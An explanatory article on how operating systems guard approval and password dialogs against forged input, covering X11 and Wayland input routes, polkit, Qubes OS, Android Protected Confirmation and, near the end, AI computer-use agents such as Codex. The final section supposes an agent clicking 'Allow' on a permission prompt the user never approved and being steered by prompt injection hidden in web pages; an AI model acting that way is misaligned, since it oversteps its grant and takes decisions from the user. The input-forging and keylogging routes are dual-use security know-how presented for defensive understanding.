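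Some of the hooks came from Trusted Extensions for Solaris, Sun's version of Unix for organizations that handle classified information. Its X server gives clients sensitivity labels. A client whose label is too high for the session can connect only if it has what Oracle calls the "Trusted Path attribute." So an X server could enforce the kind of policy the Orange Book described, at least for customers willing to label everything.

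XACE had gaps, however. Walsh wrote that the server's code for delivering events needed reworking before modules could control it properly, and that some extensions could be restricted only by blocking them completely. According to the X.Org page *Security*, XACE inherited the SECURITY extension's incomplete coverage. XACE also contains no policy of its own, so each distribution would have had to decide what every program was allowed to do.

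The obvious fix was to turn XTEST off. In the slides for *Securing X*, Packard lists this option with the note "Breaks accessibility." Packard's alternative was to make most clients untrusted and let only a few privileged ones use XTEST, capture the screen, or watch other programs' input. Windows and macOS use much the same compromise.

Some people still think X11 could have been fixed. *X11 security* demonstrates a change of a few lines to the X server that limits a keylogger to the keys typed into its own window. Window managers kept their wider access, and existing programs needed no changes. But the demonstration covers only watching keystrokes, and a fix that also covered XTEST would run into the accessibility problem.

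Readers of OSnews argued over the same point. Alfman thought X11 should have gained permission checks so users could decide which programs could record keys or take screenshots. LeFantome replied that this would still break existing programs until somebody updated them. Such breakage seems to be the main reason neither extension became the default. A distribution that switched one on would have immediately broken its users' software to stop an attack that few of them had noticed. By the time interest in the problem grew, developers were already working on Wayland.

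### How Wayland delivers a key press

Wayland is a protocol between programs and a compositor, which draws all the windows and decides which one receives each input event. A key press reaches a program in three steps.

1. The kernel reports the key press through a device file. The compositor reads it using a library called libinput. Other programs normally don't have permission to open the file.
2. The compositor decides what the key press is for. It may be one of the compositor's own shortcuts. Otherwise, the compositor chooses the window that has the focus.
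3. The compositor sends the event to the program that owns that window and to no other program.

Wayland has no general request for sending input to another program. *libei*, which describes a library that fills this gap, states that "there is no emulated input in Wayland (the protocol)" and that a program usually can't find out which window has the focus or change it. A program learns whether a key such as Shift is down only when one of its own windows gets the focus.

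X11 programs run on a Wayland desktop through Xwayland, an X server that is a client of the compositor. Inside Xwayland, X11 programs can still generally watch and control one another. But the compositor sends keystrokes to Xwayland only when an X11 window has the focus, so X11 programs can't see what the user types into a Wayland program. Xwayland can also pass XTEST requests to the compositor instead of handling them itself, and the compositor can then refuse them or require the user's permission.

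### The RemoteDesktop portal

A program that needs to control other windows under Wayland can request access through the RemoteDesktop portal. Portals are services that give programs access to things like files, the camera or the screen, usually after asking the user. Their developers designed them for sandboxed apps, but any program can use them, according to ArchWiki's *XDG Desktop Portal*.

Flatpak's *Remote Desktop* documents how a program gets permission to send input. The program opens a session and lists the devices it needs to control, which can include a keyboard, a pointer and a touchscreen. When it tries to start the session, the portal typically shows a dialog where the user chooses which devices to share and whether to share the screen too. The program can send input only after the user agrees.

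The program can also ask the portal to remember the permission, either while the program is running or until the user revokes it. If the user agrees, the portal gives the program a restore token, which the program can present next time to skip the dialog. Each token should work only once, and the portal issues a new one with every session.

The portals haven't always followed these rules. A user reported in KDE's *Persistence in the remote desktop portal does not work across reboots* that both the GNOME and KDE portals seemed to keep accepting the same token. In March 2026, Szczygieł's *Remote desktop restore token is given when restore is unchecked* reported a more serious bug, in which KDE's portal gave programs a token even if the user had left the "restore" box unchecked. A program approved for one session therefore received the means to start another. KDE fixed this in version 6.6.6.

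Programs also have to store the token. In *Reconfig wayland screen sharing with rustdesk* on KDE Discuss, a user of the remote-desktop program RustDesk found the token in the program's ordinary settings file, and deleting the line that contained it brought the dialog back. Other unsandboxed programs running under the same account can normally read such a file. Whether they could use a stolen token depends on how well the portal can tell programs apart.

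That is difficult outside a sandbox. The libei developers write that unsandboxed programs probably need a further identity check, and that the simplest solution would be for each program to announce its name. Malware can announce any name, though the name might still help users recognize honest programs. macOS ties its permissions to an app's code signature, which is much harder to fake.

The opposite problem is too many prompts. In *Linux client repeatedly opens GNOME Remote Desktop permission dialogs and ignores restore_token*, a user of ConnectWise's remote-support program, ScreenConnect, reports that GNOME's permission dialog appeared about eight times whenever the viewer started. The fault was in ScreenConnect rather than GNOME, because the program kept opening sessions and closing them immediately instead of reusing one.

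### What libei changes

Once the user has agreed, the program can ask the portal for a direct connection to the compositor through libei, a library for what its developers call "emulated input." After that connection is made, the portal has no further influence over the session.

The compositor can always identify which input comes from libei and which program sent it. libei's developers suggest that the compositor could use this information to show a warning while a program is controlling the desktop, pause all simulated input when the screen is locked, or discard it when a password prompt has the focus. They say XTEST offers none of this control in a useful form under X11.

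The last suggestion would protect approval dialogs against forged answers, even from programs that the user had allowed to control the desktop. But *libei 1.6.0*, the library's reference manual, does not require it and lets the compositor decide what to do with the events. A desktop that discarded them at every password prompt would also prevent a support technician from entering a password remotely.

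A Wayland dialog can't filter out simulated input by itself, because by the time simulated events reach an ordinary program, they are "indistinguishable from real devices," according to the *EI Protocol documentation*. Under X11, each program could decide whether to accept input simulated with XSendEvent, but under Wayland only the compositor can make that decision. If a program other than the compositor draws the dialog, the dialog's safety depends on whether the compositor recognizes that it needs protection.

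### Virtual devices in the kernel

A program can avoid the compositor's rules by using the Linux kernel module uinput to create a virtual keyboard or mouse. The compositor reads the virtual device along with the physical ones, and it is effectively identical to them. Virtual devices work under X11, under any Wayland compositor and on a text console.

To send automated input through the device file /dev/uinput, a program needs write access to it, which usually only root has. Under Wayland, ordinary programs therefore can't use this route unless someone relaxes the file permission.

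Some automation tools relax the restrictions on /dev/uinput. AutoKey, which types stored text and runs keyboard macros, lost the tools it had relied on when it moved from X11 to Wayland. According to AutoKey's documentation, its installer now gives a group called "input" access to /dev/uinput and adds the user to that group. AutoKey also reads keystrokes directly from the kernel's device files.

Group membership applies to the user's whole account, not just to AutoKey, so after the next sign-in every unsandboxed program the user starts can normally create a virtual keyboard too. On many distributions, membership also lets these programs read the real keyboard. Installing one macro program can therefore restore much of the input access that Wayland removed, for all of these programs and without a prompt for each.

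The four ways of simulating input differ in who can tell that software is responsible.

| Route | Who can use it | Can the X server or compositor filter it? | Can the receiving program recognize it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSendEvent | Any X11 client | Not by default | Yes, from the mark |
| XTEST | Any X11 client | Not in a useful way | It carries no such mark |
| libei | Programs that the compositor or portal admits | Yes | No |
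| uinput | Programs with access to the device file | Not reliably, because it looks like hardware | No |

### GNOME, KDE and wlroots

Wayland leaves most of these decisions to the compositor, so the answer to "can a program click here?" depends on the desktop.

GNOME adopted libei early. *Tracking issue for portal support*, a list from around the time of libei's first stable version, shows support already merged into Mutter, GNOME's compositor, and into GNOME's portal. It lists only an open issue for KDE's portal, though that entry may be long out of date.

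KDE Connect, which lets a phone act as the computer's mouse and keyboard, used to ask for permission every time its background process restarted. If KDE's portal remembers the session, the user gets a notification instead, according to KDE's *Add support for the persistence feature of the RemoteDesktop portal*. An attentive user can see from the notification that something has gained control, but the notification doesn't prevent it from doing so.

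wlroots is a library that developers use to build smaller compositors, such as Sway. *Support libei for input emulation* asked its developers to adopt libei for uses such as remote desktops, automated testing and perhaps password managers. The tracking list marks this as "not planned." wlroots has its own additions to the Wayland protocol, with which a program can create a virtual keyboard or pointer. These additions don't include a consent dialog, so any approval has to come from the compositor. The libei developers thought a Wayland protocol was a poor fit for this job, since a program that simulates input may have no windows and no other reason to use Wayland.

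Programs can also run code inside or alongside the compositor. AutoKey needs to list and move windows, which Wayland doesn't allow, so it installs a desktop shell extension on GNOME and generates and runs compositor scripts on KDE. Neither method simulates input, but both let AutoKey act through the compositor, which is supposed to restrict it.

### How far distributions had dropped X11 by late 2026

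By December 2026, the current versions of the two largest Linux desktops no longer offered an X11 session.

GNOME disabled its X11 session by default in version 49 (2025). Fedora's engineering committee had already approved removing the session from Fedora 43, and Ubuntu agreed to follow, according to GNOME's *X11 Session Removal FAQ* (2025). Distributions could still re-enable the session in version 49 because the code remained (heise online, *X11 in Gnome is history*). GNOME then deleted the code for version 50, scheduled for March 2026 (Linuxiac, *GNOME 50 Ends the X11 Era After Decades*).

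KDE announced in November 2025 that it planned to drop the X11 session, and it released Plasma 6.8 without one on October 14, 2026 (Holwerda, *KDE Plasma 6.8 released*, 2026). Kubuntu had stopped installing the session by default a year earlier, though users could add it back (OMG! Ubuntu, 2025).

In June 2026, the KDE developer Edmundson (2026) wrote in *EX-11* that more than 95% of Plasma 6.6 users were on Wayland, but only about 76% if the count included the many people still on the older Plasma 5.27. One company's choice of default can also change such figures quickly. Graham (2025) reported that Wayland's share of Plasma 6 users fell from 82% to 70% when Valve released a version of SteamOS, its system for gaming devices, that used Plasma 6 with X11.

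X11 also remains available with other desktops. Ubuntu tells people who need X11 to install a desktop that isn't based on GNOME. GeekRadar's *Linux Mint 27 brings Wayland to Cinnamon without retiring X11* (2026) reports that Linux Mint 27, which reached beta on November 27, 2026, officially supports Wayland in its Cinnamon desktop for the first time but still uses X11 in its default session. A user who accepts the beta's defaults therefore still has X11's input model.

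### One administrator prompt on both systems

A software store runs with the user's ordinary rights, so when the user clicks "Install", it sends the request to a system service. The service checks with polkit, which decides whether programs on a Linux desktop may do things that affect the whole system. If the rules require an administrator's password, polkit contacts an authentication agent, a program in the user's session that displays the dialog. The agent passes the password to a small privileged helper, which checks it and reports the result to polkit.

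On many X11 desktops, the agent is an ordinary X client. Malware in the user's session can't approve the request by clicking alone, because the dialog requires a password. But without any special permission, it can record the password as the user types it and later use XTEST to enter it into another dialog. The dialog therefore fails against the weakest of the four attackers.

On GNOME under Wayland, the desktop shell is both the agent that draws the dialog and the compositor that controls all input. Key presses go from the kernel to the shell without passing through any other program in the session, so an ordinary process can't read them or add its own. GNOME gets this protection without a separate desktop like the one Windows uses.

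| Who tries to answer | X11 | GNOME under Wayland |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | Can record the password and type it in later | Can't read the keys or type into the dialog |
| Process with an automation grant | Needs no grant | Needs the password, and GNOME must accept its input |
| Root process | Can already make the change | Can already make the change |
| USB keyboard or other outside source | Needs the password | Needs the password |

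The second row is the least certain for GNOME. libei allows the compositor to discard a remote-control program's keystrokes while the password dialog is open, but GNOME may not do so. The compositor also can't reliably reject keystrokes from a program that uses uinput, because they seem to come from a real keyboard. In both cases the program still needs the password, so Wayland protects this prompt mainly by stopping other programs from learning the password by monitoring keyboard input.

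GNOME's dialog is still as vulnerable to imitation as the Windows one. If the user types the password into a full-screen fake, the compositor correctly sends the keystrokes to that window because it has the focus.

Polkit can also skip the dialog. For some actions, a successful authentication stays valid for a few minutes, and administrators can write rules that allow an action without authentication. Both work the same way under X11 and Wayland.

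### The objection from unsandboxed programs

The main objection to this work, which Alfman made on OSnews, is that malware on a Linux desktop doesn't need to forge input. An unsandboxed program runs under the user's account, so it can change the user's files and startup settings and make other programs load its code the next time they start. X11 treats all of a user's programs as equally trusted, and so does the rest of the system. In Alfman's view, Wayland therefore adds a barrier between programs that can already reach each other by other means.

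GNOME loads shell extensions from the user's own files and runs their code in the same process as the polkit password dialog. Malware that can write to those files may later be able to change the program that displays the dialog, even if it cannot type into the dialog itself.

LeFantome answered that the risks aren't the same. Under X11, a program can read a banking password or take a screenshot with just a request to the server, and it leaves no traces. Tampering with the user's files takes more work and may leave some. This is a fair point about how likely an attack is to succeed or stay hidden, but it gives the user little guarantee, because malware authors can do the extra work once and reuse it.

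A better reply is that Wayland makes sandboxing more effective. A sandbox can keep an app away from the user's files and startup settings, but under X11 the app still needs a connection to the X server to show its window. Unless something restricts that connection, the app can type commands into a terminal outside the sandbox, which runs them with the user's full rights, so isolating the files gives little protection. Under Wayland, the app can't type into the terminal unless it gets permission through a portal.

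Each protection therefore depends on the other. Hofmann made a related point about X11, writing that keylogging is only one of many worries when programs run "the traditional way," with full access to files and the network. Alfman largely agreed, but objected to treating Wayland as a solution by itself and wanted desktop programs to run in separate security domains. Web hosts had already made a similar change when they gave up on making PHP separate their customers' scripts and gave each customer a different system account.

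Another reader in the discussion expected sandboxing to spread slowly because developers have to adapt their programs to it. Until they do, a user's protection depends on how each program was installed. A sandboxed app on a current GNOME desktop cannot easily answer an administrator prompt or learn the password. A script that the user downloads and runs in a terminal runs under the same compositor but can bypass it through the user's own files.

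## Prompts drawn outside the desktop: Qubes OS and Android Protected Confirmation

On GNOME, malware that can change the user's files may later be able to change the program that draws the password prompt. Qubes OS and Android Protected Confirmation avoid this by drawing prompts where the user's programs can't reach them. Qubes runs those programs in virtual machines and draws its confirmation dialogs outside them. Protected Confirmation draws its prompts in an isolated part of the phone's hardware, whose security doesn't depend on Android's kernel. This makes an answer very hard to forge, but most phones don't support Protected Confirmation because of the hardware and software it requires.

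### Small display servers

According to *Design of the EROS Trusted Window System* (Shapiro, Vanderburgh and colleagues, 2004), X11 and Windows inherited their approach to security from the Xerox Alto, an early computer whose designers assumed that programs were friendly. An X11 server, for example, can't check whether a user action authorized a paste. EROS keeps programs apart by default and passes information between them only when it can trace the transfer to a user action. A program specifies which part of its window is the Paste button, and the display server detects the click itself. The server accepts the click only if a special cursor has been visible for a minimum time, in case the program moved the button under the pointer.

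The whole system has fewer than 4,500 lines of code, about a tenth as many as Trusted X, an earlier secure version of X11. That is few enough for experts to examine thoroughly. The server draws the title bars in a built-in font, so a program can't use an altered font to disguise a title.

Shapiro and colleagues conceded that a program can copy any label their window server puts on a window's border. The server therefore gives the active window a bright border, dims the other windows, and reserves a band at the bottom of the screen for its own labels. When a trusted program asks for a password, the server also tints every other window red.

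EROS also reduces the number of dialogs that need this protection. A program can't open the user's files by itself, because only the trusted component that displays the "Save As" dialog has access to them. A malicious program could draw a perfect copy of the dialog, but it wouldn't gain access to any files. Only login and prompts for passwords and cryptographic passphrases still need the protection.

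Nitpicker, which Norman Feske and Christian Helmuth presented in 2005, was even smaller, at about 1,500 lines of code. It could show ordinary X11 programs alongside protected ones, and it labeled the windows so users could tell them apart.

According to *On the Usability of Secure GUIs*, by Filyanov, Nas and colleagues, most secure interfaces researchers have proposed reserve part of the screen for such labels. Labels help only if people look at them. The EROS work didn't test whether people do, since its one usability trial was an informal session in which a four-year-old drew a picture.

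### How Qubes OS keeps programs from clicking

Qubes OS divides a computer into virtual machines called qubes. A person might use one for work, another for banking and a third for files they don't trust. An administrative domain called dom0 controls the qubes and, by default, the screen.

According to Qubes OS's *GUI virtualization*, programs in a qube connect to that qube's own X server, which has no real screen or keyboard. A small program in the qube reports each window to a partner program in dom0, which displays it on the real screen. Dom0 sends keystrokes and clicks only to the qube whose window has the focus.

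A qube can send dom0 messages that create, move, repaint or rename its windows, but it can't send key presses or clicks. Dom0 runs an X11 server that programs in the qubes can't connect to. A program in one qube therefore can't press a button in another qube or in dom0. Qubes gives each qube its own X11 server without fixing X11 itself, so programs in the same qube can still control one another.

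The protection depends on dom0 handling the qubes' messages correctly, since a serious flaw there could let a qube take over dom0. Nearly all the messages have a fixed size, which keeps the code that reads them short.

Dom0 also draws a colored frame around each window and puts the qube's name at the start of the title. Menus normally have no frame, so dom0 draws a two-pixel one inside them. A program can draw a convincing copy of a dom0 dialog, including a fake frame, but dom0 will still draw the qube's real frame around it. A user who knows the colors and remembers to check the outer frame can spot the fake.

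### The confirmation dialog and its delay

When a program makes a request to another qube, for example to send it a file, dom0 checks a policy with three possible actions, "allow," "deny" and "ask," according to Qubes OS's *qrexec.policy*. "Allow" lets the request through without a prompt. With "ask," dom0 shows a dialog where the user approves the request and chooses the target qube. The policy can suggest a target or limit the choice to one.

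Each qube's requests reach dom0 through a process that handles only that qube, according to Qubes OS's *Qrexec*. So dom0 knows which qube sent a request, and a program can't make the dialog show a different qube as the sender. A macOS flaw that Apple fixed in 2025 let an app put another app's name on a permission prompt.

According to Qubes OS's *qrexec-policy-agent*, dom0 passes the dialog the name of the requesting qube, the requested service and the possible targets, but nothing about the contents of a file. Someone who approves a transfer therefore has to trust the sending qube about what is in the file.

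A dialog that appears while someone is typing can also receive a key press meant for something else. A program in a qube sees what the user types into its own window, so it could time a request to make this more likely. Qubes therefore keeps the OK button inactive until the dialog has had focus for a short time, and it opens the dialog with the cursor in the target field instead of on the button. In the Qubes forum thread *Operation execution dialog*, a user complained about having to press Tab twice to reach OK. A reply explained that otherwise someone pressing Enter to start a new line might approve the request by mistake.

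The delay gives people time to notice the dialog, but software that could send input to dom0 would only have to wait for the button to become active.

### USB keyboards and mice

Qubes OS's *Device handling security* warns that a virtual machine that receives input from the USB keyboard and mouse effectively controls the whole system. Qubes recommends connecting USB devices to a separate USB qube, because the code that handles them is complex and a malicious device could exploit it. But a USB keyboard's key presses then have to pass through that qube to reach dom0.

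The user can let the USB qube send keystrokes to dom0 with a line in dom0's policy, according to the Qubes OS documentation. Malware that takes over the USB qube can then send dom0 any keystrokes, including those that approve a dialog. A programmable USB keyboard like Bigham's might not need to take over anything, since the USB qube could pass on its keystrokes as if a person had typed them.

A PS/2 keyboard, an older type, avoids the problem because dom0 can read it directly. People who must type their disk password on a USB keyboard face another risk, because dom0 then has to accept USB input devices while the computer starts. Qubes advises them to unplug all other devices until they have unlocked the disk.

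### Moving the graphics out of dom0

The program that draws the dialogs must also be safe from attack, but it shares dom0 with a lot of other code. Qubes OS (2020) explained why its developers wanted to move the graphics out of dom0 and into a separate virtual machine, the GUI domain. Desktop software relies on large libraries, and even a wallpaper image could exploit a flaw in one of them. HDMI and DVI displays can also send data back to the computer, so a malicious display could attack dom0.

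With a GUI domain, such an attack would no longer give immediate control of dom0. Unlike dom0, the GUI domain can't read all of a qube's memory, only the window contents that the qube shares with it. It can start only applications that the qube has listed. But it still draws the windows and passes on the user's input, so malware that controlled it could probably approve any confirmation dialog shown there.

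Qubes OS's *GUI domain* states that the GUI domain has full administrative permissions by default, although users can make them read-only. Users who keep the default therefore lose part of the benefit.

Ideally, the GUI domain would control the graphics card. In 2020, this rarely worked, because many cards were designed to have full access to the computer and some manufacturers tried to block the arrangement. The developers therefore offered a compromise in which dom0 keeps the graphics drivers but displays only one full-screen window containing the GUI domain's desktop.

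The current instructions cover both versions but are for advanced users, and they list unresolved problems with updating dom0 and saving power. They also describe a version that people can use over a network. The Qubes OS project warns that anyone who can reach that version's server can take control of the machine, so an attacker could answer prompts without breaking into any qube.

### How Android Protected Confirmation works

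Apple's hardware check proves that somebody pressed a button, but the ordinary interface still displays what that person is approving. Android Protected Confirmation also protects the displayed text. Google introduced it with Android 9 for critical transactions such as bank transfers (Danisevskis, 2018, *Android Protected Confirmation*).

Android Protected Confirmation's prompt comes from the trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the phone that runs its own small programs. The Android Open Source Project's *Protected confirmation implementation* requires the prompt to remain secure even if an attacker has taken over or replaced Android's kernel.

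Android Developers' *Android Protected Confirmation* describes the process, which would work like this for a bank transfer:

1. The bank's app creates a signing key that works only for messages the user has confirmed. It sends the bank the matching public key and a certificate that vouches for this restriction.
2. For each transfer, the bank's server sends the app a number it has not used before. The app passes this number to Protected Confirmation with a short question, such as whether to send $500 to Jordan.
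3. A program in the trusted execution environment takes over the screen and shows the question. It ignores all input for at least one second, so that people can react to an unexpected prompt.
4. The user confirms or cancels. On the Pixel 3, the first phone with the feature, confirming takes a double press of the power button, according to 9to5Google.
5. The program tells the phone's secure key store that the user has confirmed, using what Android Open Source Project's *Android Protected Confirmation* calls a confirmation token. The key store then allows the app to sign a message containing the question and the number.
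6. The app sends the signed message to the bank, which checks it before making the transfer.

### What the server can verify

The server checks that the signature came from the key it has on file, and the certificate shows that this key can sign only confirmed messages. The number shows that the confirmation is new, so an attacker can't reuse an old one.

The server must also check the text shown to the user. The signed message can contain extra data, such as the details of the transfer, but Android Developers' *ConfirmationPrompt* warns that the user approved only the text on the screen. If the screen showed $50 and the extra data specified $5,000, the signature would still be valid. According to the same page, the safest method is for the server to generate the expected text itself and compare it with the text in the signed message.

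If the server does all this, even malware that controls the whole operating system can't change a transfer without the user having a chance to notice. It can request a transfer to the attacker, but the prompt will show the recipient and the amount. A fake prompt would be of little use, because there is no password to steal and pressing a button on the fake produces no signature. By contrast, Danisevskis points out that malware on a phone can intercept the one-time codes that banks send by text message.

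The bank still can't tell whether the user read the question. It also can't tell who pressed the button, since anyone holding the unlocked phone could have done so.

### What the hardware has to guarantee

If a phone uses physical buttons, anything that Android's kernel controls must not be able to send a signal along the button's wire. According to Google (2018), the Pixel 3's side buttons connect directly to a security chip called Titan M, so a remote attacker can't fake a press.

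Phone makers may use on-screen buttons instead. The trusted execution environment then has to control the touchscreen while the prompt is showing, and the phone maker has to clear any settings Android left in the touch controller.

The text of an Android Protected Confirmation prompt has to fit on one screen, or the phone cancels the request. The text and its accompanying data are limited to 6,144 bytes. The screen doesn't rotate, because a compromised system could use rotation to move the text or buttons misleadingly. Notifications can't cover the prompt, and a phone call cancels it. The Android Open Source Project also forbids screen-sharing programs from showing or answering the prompt.

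### TapTrap and ordinary Android dialogs

Ordinary Android permission dialogs have far less protection. They rely on users seeing what they tap, and *TapTrap* (Beer, Squarcina and colleagues, 2025) showed that a malicious app with no permissions could break this assumption. The app could access sensitive data or even erase the phone without the user knowingly approving anything.

Beer and colleagues examined 99,705 apps from the Google Play Store and found that a malicious app could trick people into tapping something in 76.3% of them. In a separate test, all 20 participants failed to notice at least one version of the attack. The sample was small, but the result suggests that telling people to be careful wouldn't be enough. The work led to two CVE entries, which are public records of security flaws.

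These are steered clicks, which Protected Confirmation makes much harder because Android can't draw over the prompt. On phones with physical buttons, the user also has to press a button to confirm, which is quite different from tapping the screen.

### Why few phones and apps adopted it

Protected Confirmation was optional from the start because it needs special hardware, according to TechTarget's *Android P security improves authentication trust and data privacy*. Google's early partners included Royal Bank of Canada and the login company Duo Security. Insulet, which makes insulin pumps, used a test system to show how a patient could confirm a dose with Protected Confirmation.

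Few others followed. Johnson, in *Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation*, a change to Android's code, blamed the high cost to phone makers and the lack of interest from app developers. Each phone needed a substantial amount of its own interface code inside the trusted execution environment, which was expensive to maintain.

Google publishes some of the code, but the Android Open Source Project says that it provides neither a secure display nor secure input. Phone makers have to supply these two parts, which are the most difficult.

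App developers also had an easier option, an Android key that works only after the user has authenticated, for example with a fingerprint. Johnson acknowledged that these keys are less secure than Protected Confirmation but noted that far more phones support them. Such a key can show that the user was present, but not what text the user saw.

Johnson's change marked the feature as deprecated, which tells developers to stop using it. A later change undid this to "fix inadvertent partial deprecation," according to OmniROM's *Revert "Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation"*. That wording leaves unclear whether Google wanted to keep the feature or retire it more completely later. The official reference page, last updated in February 2026, still describes the feature without a deprecation warning. Apps can therefore still use Protected Confirmation on phones that have it, but there is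 little sign that it has become cheaper for phone makers to support.

### The costs of separation

Protected Confirmation can exclude people with disabilities. According to Android Developers, the prompt may be unavailable while accessibility services are running, even on a phone that supports it. Someone who depends on a screen reader may therefore be unable to confirm a transfer this way. Qubes has a similar problem, because a screen reader in one qube can't operate the dialogs that dom0 draws.

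A bank could offer these customers a weaker method, but malware might then make the secure prompt fail for other customers and push them toward the weaker method too. To prevent this, the bank would have to refuse the weaker method to customers who had already set up Protected Confirmation. Those customers would have no usable method if they later needed a screen reader or bought a phone without the feature.

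The limit on text also restricts what people can approve. A question about one payment fits on a phone screen, but a contract or a long list of files doesn't. An app could show a summary, but then the user would be confirming only the summary.

Developers have to add the prompt to the app, register keys, and write the checks on the server. If the app supports several languages, the server has to produce exactly the same question in each of them. The app also needs another way to confirm transactions, because most customers' phones don't support the feature.

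## AI agents that operate the desktop, and the prompts they meet

A computer-use agent is an AI system that reads the screen and operates the mouse and keyboard, so it meets the same approval dialogs as its user. On a Mac, what it can do at those dialogs depends largely on limits its developer built into the product. Windows enforces more of these limits itself, because its elevation prompt normally appears on a desktop the agent can't reach. Amazon and Microsoft also have designs that move the agent off the user's desktop.

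### Where an agent stands

An agent takes a screenshot and sends it to an AI model, which chooses an action such as clicking a button. The agent performs the action and takes another screenshot to see the result. On a Mac, this requires the Screen Recording permission to see apps and the Accessibility permission to click and type in them. OpenAI's coding agent Codex needs both, according to OpenAI's *Computer Use*. So does Anthropic's Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*.

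The Accessibility permission allows automation, which gives the agent more privilege than an ordinary process. Coding agents usually also have a shell, which runs text commands under the user's account. Unless a sandbox restricts these commands, they can reach whatever the user's other programs can. Rules about where the agent may click therefore limit only part of what it can do.

An agent can answer a permission prompt in the user's place even without an attacker. Suppose a user asks an agent to set up a video-calling app, and the app requests access to the microphone. The agent may click Allow because that is the obvious next step in the task, and the operating system then records a decision that the user never made. An attacker can also cause this through prompt injection, by hiding instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads while it works.

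Limits on an agent can come from the operating system or from the product's code. A limit enforced by the operating system should hold even when the agent's software is faulty or the model has followed an attacker's instructions. A product limit, such as a list of apps the agent won't use, works only if the code is correct and the agent has no other way to perform the same action. For shell commands, OpenAI's Codex has a sandbox, enforced by the operating system, that limits what the commands can access, and a separate approval policy that determines when Codex has to stop and ask for approval.

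### What Codex may not click

OpenAI released computer use for Codex on the Mac in April 2026. Codex asks before it uses each app, and the user can choose "Always allow" to stop it from asking again about that app. Even with the user's approval, according to OpenAI, there are four things it can't do:

- operate terminal apps
- operate Codex itself
- authenticate as an administrator
- approve security and privacy permission prompts.

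OpenAI doesn't let Codex operate terminal apps or its own window because, it says, doing so could bypass Codex's security policies. Codex normally runs shell commands in a sandbox, but a command typed into the Mac's Terminal app would run outside it. If Codex could click in its own window, it could approve its own requests.

Both are product limits, although macOS could enforce similar ones from version 27.3, which lets users choose which apps a program may control.

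macOS does more to enforce the ban on authenticating as an administrator, because the dialog requires a password or a fingerprint and Codex normally has neither.

It is less clear whether privacy prompts resist automated input, because they usually need only a click. OpenAI doesn't explain whether macOS rejects Codex's clicks on these prompts or Codex never makes them. The script that pressed Allow on the local-network prompt in 2025 suggests that macOS doesn't always reject automated clicks. If only Codex prevents these clicks, a flaw in Codex could allow one, and macOS might accept it.

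The ban on answering prompts also doesn't necessarily cover settings. OpenAI advises users to stay present when Codex works on account, security, privacy, network, payment or credential settings, which implies that Codex can get into them. The more important switches are in System Settings, so their main protection is the password that macOS may ask for.

OpenWork, a competing Mac agent, is stricter in that it does not operate system permission settings, terminal apps or itself. Its developers tell users to enter passwords and handle security prompts themselves. It also leaves standard password fields out of what it sends to the AI model, although this fails if an app hasn't marked the field correctly.

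Under such rules, the agent has to wait for a person whenever a prompt appears, but people often use agents so that they can do something else. OpenAI's next feature was for users who were away from their Macs.

### Locked use

In May 2026, OpenAI let people send Codex tasks from a phone and have it operate apps on a Mac with a locked screen. Previously, the Mac had to stay unlocked, so anyone who walked past could have used it. Heise online's *OpenAI Codex controls Mac even in locked state* called that setup insecure.

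Screen Recording and Accessibility aren't enough to get past the lock screen. Codex therefore installs an authorization plug-in, a type of component that Apple provides so that developers can add their own checks to the way macOS signs people in and unlocks the screen. The user has to turn the feature on first. After that, according to OpenAI, it works like this:

1. The user starts a task from a connected device, such as a phone, while the Mac is locked.
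2. When the task needs an app, Codex asks to unlock the Mac.
3. Codex checks whether the request belongs to an active, trusted computer-use turn, meaning a stretch of work that the agent is doing at that moment. If not, it refuses, and someone has to unlock the Mac by hand.
4. The Mac unlocks for a short time. Codex covers every display so that nobody nearby can see the desktop.
5. If Codex detects input from the Mac's own keyboard or pointer, it locks the screen again. It won't unlock the Mac automatically until someone has done so manually.

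An image OpenAI published shows the cover with the message "Codex is Using Your Mac" and an invitation to press any key or click to unlock, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked*.

Step 5 handles the programmable USB keyboard well because Codex treats any local input as a reason to stop, so the device's first keystroke should lock the Mac. But Codex also has to tell its own clicks from local input, or it would lock itself out, and OpenAI doesn't describe how Codex does this.

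The lock screen is a credential prompt that macOS enforces against every program, including those with an automation grant. With locked use, macOS still unlocks the Mac, but OpenAI's code decides when a request is legitimate. OpenAI says other apps and local processes can't use the plug-in to unlock the Mac. That assurance depends on OpenAI's own check, which is similar to the Windows check on accessibility software, where Forshaw found several mistakes.

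The Mac's lock also comes to depend on the security of the owner's phone and account. Someone who got hold of the unlocked phone or took over the account could presumably start a task that looks legitimate. They wouldn't see the desktop directly, but they could ask Codex to do things there.

The limits on prompts still apply when the computer is locked. MacRumors reports that administrator prompts remained off-limits to the agent when the feature launched. If one appears while the owner is away, the task should stall, which is inconvenient but safer than letting the agent approve it.

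### Codex on Windows

Codex gained computer use on Windows on May 29, 2026, according to The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI rolls out Windows support for Codex's Computer Use* (2026). It works on the active desktop and moves the real pointer, so the user can't keep working in the same session. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex Computer Use on Windows*, lists three ways around this: steering the task from a phone, running Codex in a virtual machine, or leaving it to run and reading the results later. Vaughan also reports that locked use is not available on Windows.

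Vaughan, who bases the list of limits on OpenAI's documentation, also writes that User Account Control (UAC) prompts and security dialogs are "out of scope." Windows should enforce this for UAC prompts as long as Codex runs with ordinary rights, even if the user has moved the prompts off the secure desktop. The same statement from OpenAI is therefore much easier to rely on for a UAC prompt than for a Mac privacy prompt.

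Windows also restricts Codex's shell commands. OpenAI's *Windows* describes two versions of the sandbox. The stronger one contains commands by running them under separate accounts with few rights and by applying file permissions and firewall rules. The weaker one runs them under the user's own account, with a restricted access token and weaker network restrictions.

Both versions run the commands on a private desktop by default, so a command can't press a button on the user's desktop by sending it a message. For software that needs the older behavior, a setting runs commands on the user's desktop instead.

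Windows separates the shell commands that Codex runs from the windows on the user's desktop. The part of Codex that operates apps has to be on that desktop, so the limits on which ordinary apps it may use there come mostly from OpenAI's own rules.

Setting up Codex's stronger sandbox requires an administrator's approval in a UAC prompt. If the user declines, or company policy blocks the setup, Codex can fall back to the weaker one. The prompt shows only which program is requesting administrator rights, not that the program will use them to restrict itself. A cautious user may therefore refuse a reasonable but unexpected request and end up with less protection from the agent.

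### Claude Code's warnings and tiers

Claude Code runs in a terminal, and its computer use feature was a research preview only on the Mac. Anthropic's desktop app offers the same feature on Mac and Windows.

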